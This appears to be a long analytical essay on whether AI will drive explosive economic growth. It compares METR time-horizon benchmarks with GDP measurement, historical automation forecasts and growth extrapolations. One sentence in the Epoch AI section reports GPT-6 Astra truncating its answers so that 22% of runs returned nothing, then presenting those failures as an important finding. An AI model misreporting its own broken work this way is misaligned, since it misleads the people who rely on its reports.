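In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly, and that their pace will determine how fast society changes. They use the essay to announce STABL, a non-profit they founded to study these bottlenecks.

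Kapoor and colleagues place their view on a chart with two axes, one for taking AI's potential seriously and the other for taking the obstacles seriously. Many heads of AI companies score high only on the first, because they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. People who want to fit AI into existing professions and rules score high only on the second. Kapoor and colleagues want more work from people who take both seriously.

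Kapoor and colleagues give the example of an enthusiast who claims that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases and a sceptic who answers that clinical trials take years. They agree with the sceptic about trials but object to ending the discussion there. They ask what prevents researchers from testing more drugs in computer simulations, and how regulators could work differently. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

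This makes slow adoption partly a choice. A country that reformed its drug trials and licensing rules could get more growth from the same AI than one that didn't. The theory is also hard to test, because Kapoor and colleagues don't estimate how quickly institutions can change or how much growth would follow. Their view is compatible with growth of 2% or 8%, as well as Moll and Imas's 4 to 5%.

Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers "unambiguously". Leading conferences also reject most papers by human researchers, so the rejections are only moderate evidence against automated research. The team plans to repeat the tests as models improve, which will be more informative than a single round.

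### From code to users

Software is well suited to fast adoption of AI, because programmers already work on computers, know the tools well and need no new factory. If AI's gains shrink before they reach customers even in software, they will probably shrink more in hospitals or construction.

If a company tells its developers to produce more using AI, and each then submits twice as many pull requests (proposed changes to the code), that doesn't necessarily mean their productivity has doubled.

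A developer with a target can produce two pull requests by splitting one change in half, and the number of pull requests can't show whether customers got better software. Somebody also has to review the code. If each change takes as long to review as before, twice as many changes need twice as much of the reviewers' time.

Review is only one of the steps between writing code and releasing it. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, with 50 spent writing code and 50 spent reviewing, testing and installing it. If AI triples the speed of writing and changes nothing else, a release takes about 67 hours, so the same staff can produce 50% more releases. Even if writing the code took no time, they could produce only twice as many.

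At the top of that range, programmers do 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release involves more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra code may have made releases larger or better, and some may be waiting for review or not worth releasing. The 180% increase in coding is the highest estimate, so the typical gap between growth in coding and growth in releases is probably smaller.

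Releasing more apps doesn't necessarily lead to more downloads. AI can help programmers finish apps, but it doesn't give people more time to use them. New apps compete with one another and with the apps people already have. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, though. They exclude software that companies write for their own staff, and one excellent program may be worth more than a hundred mediocre ones.

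This is the weak-link argument on a small scale, and the weak links may not be permanent. AI can also review and test code. If it becomes reliable enough for companies to release software without a person checking every change, releases should start to catch up with coding. Finding users for the software would still be a problem.

### Workers that install themselves

Technologists can reply, as Besiroglu did to Clancy, that an AI able to act as a worker needs less reorganisation around it than earlier machines did. A company that hires a remote accountant provides a login, some documents and a manager, and could do the same for an AI. The AI could also do much of its own installation by connecting old databases, writing manuals and training staff.

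If existing firms still moved too slowly, new ones could replace them. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sorts opinion on AI and jobs into several camps. The "alarmed" camp fears that competition from businesses built around AI will speed up layoffs. Human firms disappear through such competition in Imas and colleagues' model. The "patient" camp expects considerable delays in adoption because AI is brittle and makes errors, and because changing how firms work is difficult.

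Data from 2026 show that AI use is growing extremely fast. Cathie Wood, head of the investment firm ARK Invest, said that the number of tokens AI models process, the small pieces of text they read and write, had risen 25-fold in a year. By comparison, electricity took nearly four decades to overtake steam. Wood predicted that the surge would probably push American economic growth into double digits. According to 虎嗅网, she posted this on the day the government reported second-quarter growth at an annual rate of only 1.5%, below the market forecast of 2.1%.

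A 25-fold rise in tokens means much less than a 25-fold rise in useful work. An agent that tries ten approaches before it finds one that works uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering the same question. ARK also estimates that the cost of running AI has fallen by more than 90%. If both figures apply to the same year, spending on tokens rose at most 2.5-fold. ARK's own assumptions of 5 to 7% annual productivity growth and about 1% workforce growth add up to 6 to 8% real growth, which is below double digits.

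Xi Chunying points out in the 虎嗅网 article that GDP measures the value added by production, not the amount of activity. A flood of AI-written material may mainly push down its price. Xi also worries that investment in AI draws money away from traditional companies and raises their borrowing costs. That would slow adoption, because those are the firms that need to reorganise. Xi expects American growth of 1.5 to 3% over the next year or two, and 4 to 5% in three to five years if firms adopt AI on a large scale.

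In May 2026, Bank of America put AI's measured effect on output so far at only 0.1%, compared with global growth of 3.5% (Fortune, 2026). The bank thinks AI will prove more powerful than electricity or the internet, and that the eventual productivity gain could be ten times what the economy shows now. Even that gain would be only 1%, less than Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023.

Investment in AI is also already adding to growth. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva says AI spending is keeping global growth near 3% (Stan, 2026, *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*). Asian hardware makers have gained the most. This growth comes from building the machines, so it would appear in the figures even if nobody found a profitable use for them.

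The entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, thinks productivity will not rise until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building things with it. That may explain why new products are scarce, but it can't explain why productivity isn't growing. A firm that produces the same output with fewer workers has raised its productivity, and Acemoglu's formula includes such savings. If they barely show up in the national figures, either few firms have made them or they are small.

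These figures are a problem for the technologists' reply, because use has spread quickly without a matching rise in output. Technologists can answer that their claim hasn't been properly tested, since most of today's AI still can't replace a whole worker. The first proper test will probably come in software. If AI can take over reviewing, testing and installation as well as coding, software releases should start to rise about as fast as the amount of code programmers produce.

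## What benchmarks and GDP each measure

AI can now complete some software tasks that take a person about a week, yet its measured effect on output is still tiny. Both findings can be correct because a benchmark, or standard test, measures whether AI can do a task when somebody sets it up, while GDP measures what an economy produces, weighted by what buyers pay. A forecaster who watches only one measure can predict it accurately and still be badly wrong about the other.

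### How METR builds a time horizon

The best-known benchmark in this debate is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine-learning research. One of the easiest is to pick out the shell script from a list of four files, which takes a person about three seconds. A much harder one is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies, which takes about eight hours.

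Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR recorded how long their successful attempts took. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

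The horizon describes how hard a task is, and AI usually finishes much sooner than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average, and the chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

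METR is more confident about the trend than about any one model's horizon. In January 2026, METR (2026) published one of the paper's main authors' list of the measure's limits. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the error range was from under two hours to over twenty. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set that month, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

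Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

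### What the tests leave out

Most employers want more than a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. If the ratio is five and the curve keeps its shape, a model with a horizon of one working week has these limits:

| Success rate needed | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 98% | 26 minutes |

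The bottom rows extend the curve well beyond what METR has measured. Estimating a horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 very different tasks of every length. But the METR author thinks some work needs at least 98% to be worth automating, especially when mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

For other work, the value of an unreliable AI depends on how long its output takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours and AI gets it right half the time. Somebody checks every result and redoes the failures from scratch. If checking takes two hours, the average time per task falls to six hours (2 + 0.5 × 8), a saving of 25%. If checking takes five hours, the average rises to nine hours, and the firm is better off without AI.

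Like the time horizon, that sum leaves out the price of the AI. Some AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The sum also leaves out liability, because a failed test harms nobody, whereas an accountant who signs false accounts can end up in court. A firm may therefore keep paying a person to check work that AI almost always gets right.

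The human times also come from people who are new to the task. When METR tried real problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI's performance matched the contractors' times. A contractor's 40-hour week might be 2 to 8 hours of work for a maintainer. Horizons are also far shorter outside software, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen.

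### Tests on real work

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents affect its research. According to Udinmwen, agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running finished models). The 50% horizon for this kind of work is probably a few hours, far short of a week.

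In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converts models' benchmark scores into METR horizons and compares them with the companies' internal figures. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work merely lagged behind the tests, a 33-fold gap would be a lag of about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. But four months is a short period, and researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some progress.

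AI models seem particularly weak at judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests of AI (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR's staff did not find any of the designs useful.

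Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular work, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the standards for employees, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met the standard.

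But Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step. A model that improves from 30% to 65% of the required standard may save little labour, while gaining the last few points can let a firm hand the task to the model. So weak results on real work today are poor evidence that the economic effects will stay small.

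Forecasters can agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about when AI will reach human level. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI.

### How GDP counts a product that gets cheap

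GDP has to combine haircuts with computer chips, and prices provide the common unit. Growth in each product counts in proportion to what people spend on it:

growth of GDP ≈ share of good 1 × growth of good 1 + share of good 2 × growth of good 2 + …

Suppose an economy produces only computing and haircuts. Over twenty years, computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, and people spend half as much on it.

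| | At the start | After twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a unit of computing | $1 | $0.01 |
| Spending on computing | $2 | $1 |
| Units of computing | 2 | 100 |
| Price of a haircut | $1 | $1 |
| Spending on haircuts | $98 | $99 |
| Number of haircuts | 98 | 99 |

The economy now produces fifty times as much computing. Total output has grown by 99% at the original prices but by only 2% at the final prices. American statisticians avoid choosing between the two by updating the prices every year and linking the yearly growth rates. If the changes happen steadily, this method gives total growth of about 7%, or a third of a percentage point a year.

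Computing output grows by about 22% a year in this example. This adds about 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth in the first year but only 0.2 in the last, because computing's share of spending has halved. A technologist could truthfully report a fifty-fold increase in computing output while an economist reported almost no change in GDP growth.

The falling weight is reasonable because a price roughly reflects what one more unit is worth to a buyer. Someone with plenty of computing power may pay only a cent for more, even if losing all of it would be a disaster.

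The American computer industry has followed a similar path. In Jones's data, its share of the economy is about 3%, near the lowest since 1985, although computers have since spread to almost every home and office. An industry of that size adds 0.6 percentage points to GDP growth if its output grows by 20% a year. That is a large part of America's usual 2% growth, so computers have mattered even though Karpathy could not see them in the GDP curve. But the industry would have to double its output every year to add 3 points.

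Jones's estimate that unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2% uses the same weighting. AI could have a much larger effect if spending on it keeps rising as it gets cheaper, because its weight would then grow. ARK's figures are compatible with such a rise in spending.

### Free products and better ones

GDP leaves out most of the value people get from free products because those products have no price. If a family cancels a $200 encyclopedia subscription because a free chatbot answers its questions better, the family's spending on reference works falls to zero. GDP may still include the advertising or computer equipment that supports the chatbot, but it doesn't count the improvement in the answers.

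Economists have tried to estimate what such products are worth by asking how much money people would accept to give them up. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers found that the median American wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year. If every adult valued them that highly, the total would be about a fifth of GDP. Counting that value in GDP would have added about one percentage point a year to growth over the twenty years in which search engines became common.

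The true figure is probably much lower, because the question about search engines was hypothetical and nobody had to go without them. Even with this generous estimate, growth would rise only from 2% to 3%, far short of 10 or 30%. Free products are a good reason to think GDP understates the benefits of technology, but they can't explain most of the gap between the forecasts.

Quality improvements are also hard to count. If this year's laptop costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast, statisticians can treat the difference as a price cut. They have adjusted computer prices this way since the 1980s. The adjustment is much harder to make for a chatbot subscription that stays at $20 a month while the model behind it improves. A model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily worth twice as much to its users, and many may notice no difference.

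When a firm uses AI, GDP includes the benefit only if the firm produces more, or if the people and money this frees up produce something elsewhere. An AI that writes better internal memos may therefore have no measurable effect on GDP.

### Tasks or occupations

Even when everyone is forecasting capability, the dates can vary widely with the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, conducted in the autumn of 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. One question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another was when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. For both, researchers were told to consider only whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt the machines.

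| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2016 date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which researchers expected full automation of labour to take 122 years. In 2023, the forecast dates for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart. It's hard to see how machines could do every task but not every occupation, since an occupation is mostly a collection of tasks.

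Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider four specific occupations, including surgeons and lorry drivers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have made them more cautious. They may also have ignored the instruction about adoption, in which case the later date partly reflects the slow adoption they expected.

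The form of the question also changed the dates. Researchers asked for the year by which all tasks had a 50% chance of being feasible put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

These forecasts are also out of date. Respondents to the same survey put AI's solution of a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away. OpenAI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, after about three. Moving every other date forward by the same proportion would be rash, because solving equations is very different from wiring a house, which respondents put 17 years away.

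People disagree about what counts as machine intelligence as well as when it will arrive. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that matches most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and thinks Claude Fable 5.2 nearly meets this definition. He points out that the definition excludes most jobs, because they also involve people or physical things. Kwa and colleagues use a definition from the researcher Richard Ngo, which requires AI to outperform most knowledgeable people who have a month to do a task. Someone who says AGI has nearly arrived and someone who expects it in 2047 may therefore have the same opinion of today's models.

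### From 47% of jobs to 9%

An earlier dispute about automation also depended on whether researchers counted occupations or tasks. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They defined high risk as a probability above 70%. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged by hand whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702 occupations, based on the abilities each one requires, such as originality and manual dexterity.

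Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, kept the 70% threshold but used a survey of what individual workers do. They found 9% of US jobs at or above that threshold. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, yet only about a quarter of those clerks worked without teamwork or face-to-face contact. Counting whole occupations hides such differences between people with the same job title.

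The judgments also depended on who made them. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) found that experts in AI and robotics thought fewer occupations were at risk than people outside the field did.

American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and about 158 million in 2024. The mass unemployment that many people took the 47% to forecast within a decade did not happen, but Frey and Osborne had said they were not estimating how many jobs would actually disappear. Their ranking of occupations is harder to defend, because it gave developers of software applications about a 4% chance of automation, and AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it. Later researchers mostly followed Arntz and her colleagues in counting tasks, which led to the exposure ratings that Acemoglu uses.

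### What remains once the measure is fixed

Benchmarks and GDP both leave out some of what people would most like to know, including how much free time AI gives them and who gains from it. If AI cuts the time a family spends on its tax return from ten hours to one, neither measure includes the nine hours saved. In Korinek and Suh's twenty-year scenario, GDP grows very fast while wages collapse. A model's test score would be the same whether its owners kept all the profits or shared them.

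Some disputes largely disappear once people agree on what they are measuring. Computers can have transformed daily life without making GDP grow faster. The 47% and 9% estimates measure different things about the same labour market. Arguments about whether AGI has arrived are often about whether the term means doing Mollick's "most intellectual tasks" or every task a person can do.

The dispute over explosive growth continues even when both sides measure growth the same way. Moll's and MacAskill's sides agreed on an exact measure and bet against each other on it.

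## Which past to extrapolate from

The two sides of the bet agreed on a measure of growth, but that doesn't settle which period of history the next seven years will resemble. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and extending that trend gives 2%. But growth in world output has sped up enormously since people began to farm, and a forecaster who expects that pattern to continue will predict much faster growth.

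### Two percent for 150 years

At 2% a year, income rises about twentyfold in 150 years. American income has stayed close to that path through wars, the Great Depression and, as Conversable Economist points out, many inventions, including electric light, antibiotics and the internet. Growth continued at about 2% after 1970 even as computing became much cheaper, though someone who had known then how far its price would fall might well have forecast an economic revolution.

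One explanation is that growth would have slowed without the inventions. Jones suggests in slides from February 2026 that this may be what happened. Because new ideas get harder to find, an economy might need something like electricity or the internet every few decades just to keep growing at 2%, and AI could be the next such invention. He calls this view pessimistic but possible.

Growth economists mostly expect the past trend to continue. Alma Mater reports that Besiroglu opened his Stanford seminar with a survey of leading growth economists, including Angus Deaton, Robert Gordon and Jones. They overwhelmingly expected world growth of about 2% a year over the coming century, and most were 90% confident that it would be between 1 and 4%. Besiroglu contrasted them with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who gives a 40% chance of a Dyson sphere by 2040. A Dyson sphere is a structure built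 around a star to capture its energy.

*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compares a survey of experts with a statistical projection. Its median forecast for growth in world income per person from 2010 to 2100 is 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. The paper considers growth much more uncertain than existing forecasts imply, but its estimates still make explosive growth unlikely. A single decade of 30% annual growth, with 2.1% in the other eighty years, would raise the average to 4.9%. Assuming a normal distribution, the chance of an average that high is under 1%.

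The 2% line is weaker evidence than it looks. The American government's annual figures begin in 1929, and historians reconstructed the earlier ones. The line also covers only one country, mostly while it led the world in technology. Angus Maddison estimated that American income per person grew only about 1.3% a year between 1820 and 1870, so the line begins just after growth sped up.

Some of the causes of the steady growth also can't continue. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), Jones attributed about 80% of recent American growth to longer education and a rising share of people working in research. Years of schooling can't keep rising forever. If both increases stop and nothing replaces them, growth should fall below 2%. Anyone who forecasts 2% growth for another century is therefore assuming that something, perhaps AI, will replace them.

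### Two million years of acceleration

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to about two thousand years of world population estimates. Population had grown faster as it got larger, and their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

Kremer, who also developed the O-ring model, extended the population record to a million years and explained the curve with a plausible feedback loop. For most of history, extra food led to more children rather than richer parents, and more people meant more inventors, who found ways to grow more food. The loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. Besiroglu thinks AI workers would restore it.

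Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted long-term economic growth with a series of exponential modes instead of one accelerating curve. In each mode, the economy doubles at a steady pace until a faster mode takes over.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
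| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Another jump of that size would cut the economy's doubling time from 6.3 years to about two weeks. Hanson admits it is hard to see how an economy could grow so fast, but notes that forecasts of the earlier transitions would have sounded just as fantastic.

The data behind these steps are very sparse. Hanson has 54 data points for two million years, and only two of them come from before 10,000 BC. The output figures for most of that time are really population figures. The economic historian Brad De Long inferred income per person from population growth, a relation that seems to hold when people are poor.

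Another set of growth modes fits nearly as well but gives very different forecasts. When Hanson simply adds four modes together, the average error is 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. He also refitted both versions using only data up to 1900. The four-mode version then forecast that world output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, while the three-mode version, which he prefers, forecast 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

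The three-mode version has also fit the data poorly since he published it. Its parameters imply that world growth should have reached about 5.5% by 2020 and kept rising towards 11.6%, but growth is now 3 to 3.5%, which doubles output every 20 to 23 years.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* leaves open whether growth has accelerated smoothly or in steps. If the acceleration was smooth, 150 years of steady American growth is evidence that it has ended, whereas long steady stretches are normal if it came in steps. A farmer in 1500 who extrapolated from the previous thousand years would have forecast growth of less than 0.1% a year, and would have been right for a couple of centuries.

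The odds of another transition depend on whether one measures time in years or in economic growth, and two past cases are too few to show which measure is better. Two transitions in roughly ten thousand years suggest a chance of about 2% per century. Hanson also counts doublings of world output within each growth mode. Hunting and farming each added eight or nine doublings before a faster mode arrived. Industry has already added more than nine, so by that count the next transition is overdue.

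Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* makes a more modest argument from the same history. Growth has increased greatly over the long run and nobody fully understands why, so a forecaster should give some probability to another increase. A model published by Open Philanthropy builds on the work of Kremer and Hanson, and its author notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the Enlightenment. This seems a good reason to give explosive growth a higher probability than the 1% or less implied by a bell curve centered on 2% growth, but it is not a reason to expect explosive growth by 2033.

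### Why electric factories took forty years

In 1987 Robert Solow, who devised the growth model that Moll and Imas extend, wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. Three years later, the economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that electricity had gone through the same stage.

A nineteenth-century factory usually had one big steam engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and leather belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. Machines that needed a lot of power had to stand near the engine, and the whole system kept turning even when only a few machines were in use. Owners often built several storeys high to keep the shafts short.

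Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put everything in a light single-storey building and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

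This required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still worked. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Productivity growth in manufacturing jumped only in the 1920s, once electricity had overtaken steam. David found that the spread of motors could statistically account for about half of the jump.

The gains from steam were also slow to arrive. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to affect it much.

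The effect of computers eventually appeared in the productivity statistics as well. American output per hour grew about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, then about 3% a year until 2004. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, attributed about two thirds of the initial increase in growth to making and using information technology. After 2004, growth fell back to roughly its old rate.

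So AI's tiny measured effect on output today is weak evidence that its eventual effect will be small. But it isn't evidence of a large effect either, because technologies that never have one also show no visible effect in their early years. Past gains give little support to forecasts of explosive growth. An extra 1.5 percentage points of annual growth for nine years left American output per hour about 14% higher. If AI did the same, growth would be about 3.5% for a decade, less than the 4 to 5% that Moll and Imas expect.

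The lags may be getting shorter. Kishtainy notes that the gains from computing came faster than those from steam, and AI runs on computers and networks that firms already have. But the length of a lag depends heavily on the starting date. Computing's main gains took 24 years to arrive, counting from the first microprocessor in 1971, or over 40 counting from the first commercial computers. A 24-year lag from the release of ChatGPT would put AI's main gains in the mid-2040s. David's mechanism is a reason to watch how many firms have rebuilt their work around AI, since many factories had electricity for years before they benefited much from it.

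### Any work a man can do

Herbert Simon helped found the field of artificial intelligence and later won the Nobel prize in economics. In 1958 he and Allen Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote a program that proved theorems in logic, and they extrapolated from its success. In 1958 they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, almost thirty years late, and by 1985 machines could do only a small part of human work. Success at proving theorems was a poor guide to most other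 work, as would be suggested by Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers handle abstract reasoning more easily than perception and movement.

Simon's economics held up far better. He argued that even very capable machines would not cause mass unemployment, because people would move to the work where they had the greatest relative advantage. In a 1966 letter to the *New York Review of Books*, he called automation a bogeyman and said the economic problems of his generation and the next would be problems of scarcity.

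Many people disagreed. In 1964 a group of activists, academics and technologists sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, which warned that automated production would need ever fewer workers and called for a guaranteed income. Congress set up a commission that year to study the question, and Solow was a member.

The commission's 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, found that output per hour had grown about 3.2% a year since 1947, up from 2% in the previous 35 years. The commissioners did not see this as a sharp break and expected none in the next decade. They wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work," and blamed unemployment mainly on weak demand for goods and services.

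The commissioners were right about jobs. Unemployment had been almost 7% in 1961, and it fell below 4% in 1966 as tax cuts and military spending raised demand. American employment grew from 71 million in 1965 to 107 million in 1985. But they were wrong about productivity, because its growth slowed abruptly around 1973, within the ten years their forecast covered. They had extended the recent trend and missed the slowdown, and critics now expect forecasters who extend the 2% trend to make the same error.

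This episode is good evidence against trusting predicted dates for human-level machines when the predictions are based on a few impressive programs. It is much weaker evidence about what such machines would do to an economy, because no one built them. It therefore doesn't prove that fears of automation are always wrong, although people often cite it as proof.

### Copper and World Dynamics

In the 1970s the engineers were the pessimists. Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer at MIT, published *World Dynamics* in 1971. His computer model linked population, investment, natural resources, pollution and food. In its main run, dwindling resources ended growth and population fell. A team led by his former student Dennis Meadows built a larger version for *The Limits to Growth* (1972). They concluded that if current trends continued, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years.

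William Nordhaus, who later co-wrote the growth survey with Christensen and Gillingham, replied in 1973 with *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*. He complained that Forrester had drawn none of the model's relationships from real data. Forrester assumed that birth rates rise with living standards, other things being equal, although richer countries have lower birth rates. He also left out technical progress and the substitution of other inputs for scarce resources. Nordhaus showed that the forecast of collapse depended on these choices.

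Forrester and two colleagues answered that Nordhaus had compared one isolated part of the model with data in which everything else was changing too. Their objection was reasonable for birth rates, since the full model allowed for other influences on them. But they had no good evidence for holding technology fixed.

*The Limits to Growth* also includes a simple calculation that is easier to check. If known reserves would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, they will last

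years left = ln(1 + r × s) ÷ r

Copper reserves would have lasted 36 years at a constant rate of use (s), but use was growing 4.6% a year (r), so the formula gives 21 years. With five times the reserves, it gives only 48. Meadows and colleagues included the formula to show how little time a larger stock adds when use grows exponentially.

On the 21-year figure, copper would have run out in the early 1990s. Instead, annual mine output more than tripled between 1972 and 2024. Known reserves rose from 308 million to about a billion tonnes, even though miners dug up more than twice that original amount over the period. Reserves include only what companies have found and can mine at a profit, so they grow when companies explore more or learn to use poorer ore. Consumption also grew by only about 2.4% a year, partly because glass fibre and aluminium replaced copper in some uses.

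Nordhaus clearly had the better method for copper. The larger forecast of collapse is harder to judge, because Meadows and colleagues placed it in the twenty-first century. The physicist Graham Turner found in 2008 that thirty years of data had followed their main scenario fairly closely. But that scenario has growth continuing for most of those years, as nearly everyone expected, so the match is weak evidence for the later collapse.

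The engineers did better on pollution. *The Limits to Growth* reported a forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach about 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. Rising prices encourage people to find more copper or use less of it, but nobody had to pay for putting carbon dioxide into the air, so the response Nordhaus relied on was missing. He spent much of his later career on that problem.

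### Solar power

Forecasters who extended a technical trend predicted solar costs better than the economic models did. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Rupert Way, Matthew Ives, Penny Mealy and Doyne Farmer, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall in the 2010s. The projections came from the large models of energy and the economy that governments use for climate policy. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year.

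| Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020, if 2010 is 100 |
|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77 |
| 6% (faster than any projection) | 54 |
| 15% (actual) | 20 |

Way and colleagues blame assumptions that modellers had added by hand. Many models had a minimum cost below which solar could not fall, or a limit on how quickly countries could install it. Actual costs fell below several of these minimums.

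The alternative they recommend is Wright's law, named after an aircraft engineer who described it in 1936:

cost = starting cost × (total produced so far ÷ starting total)^(−b)

Each doubling of total production lowers the cost by the same percentage. For solar panels, the reduction has been roughly 20%, which makes b about 0.32. Way and colleagues tested methods of this kind on past data for more than fifty technologies before using them to forecast.

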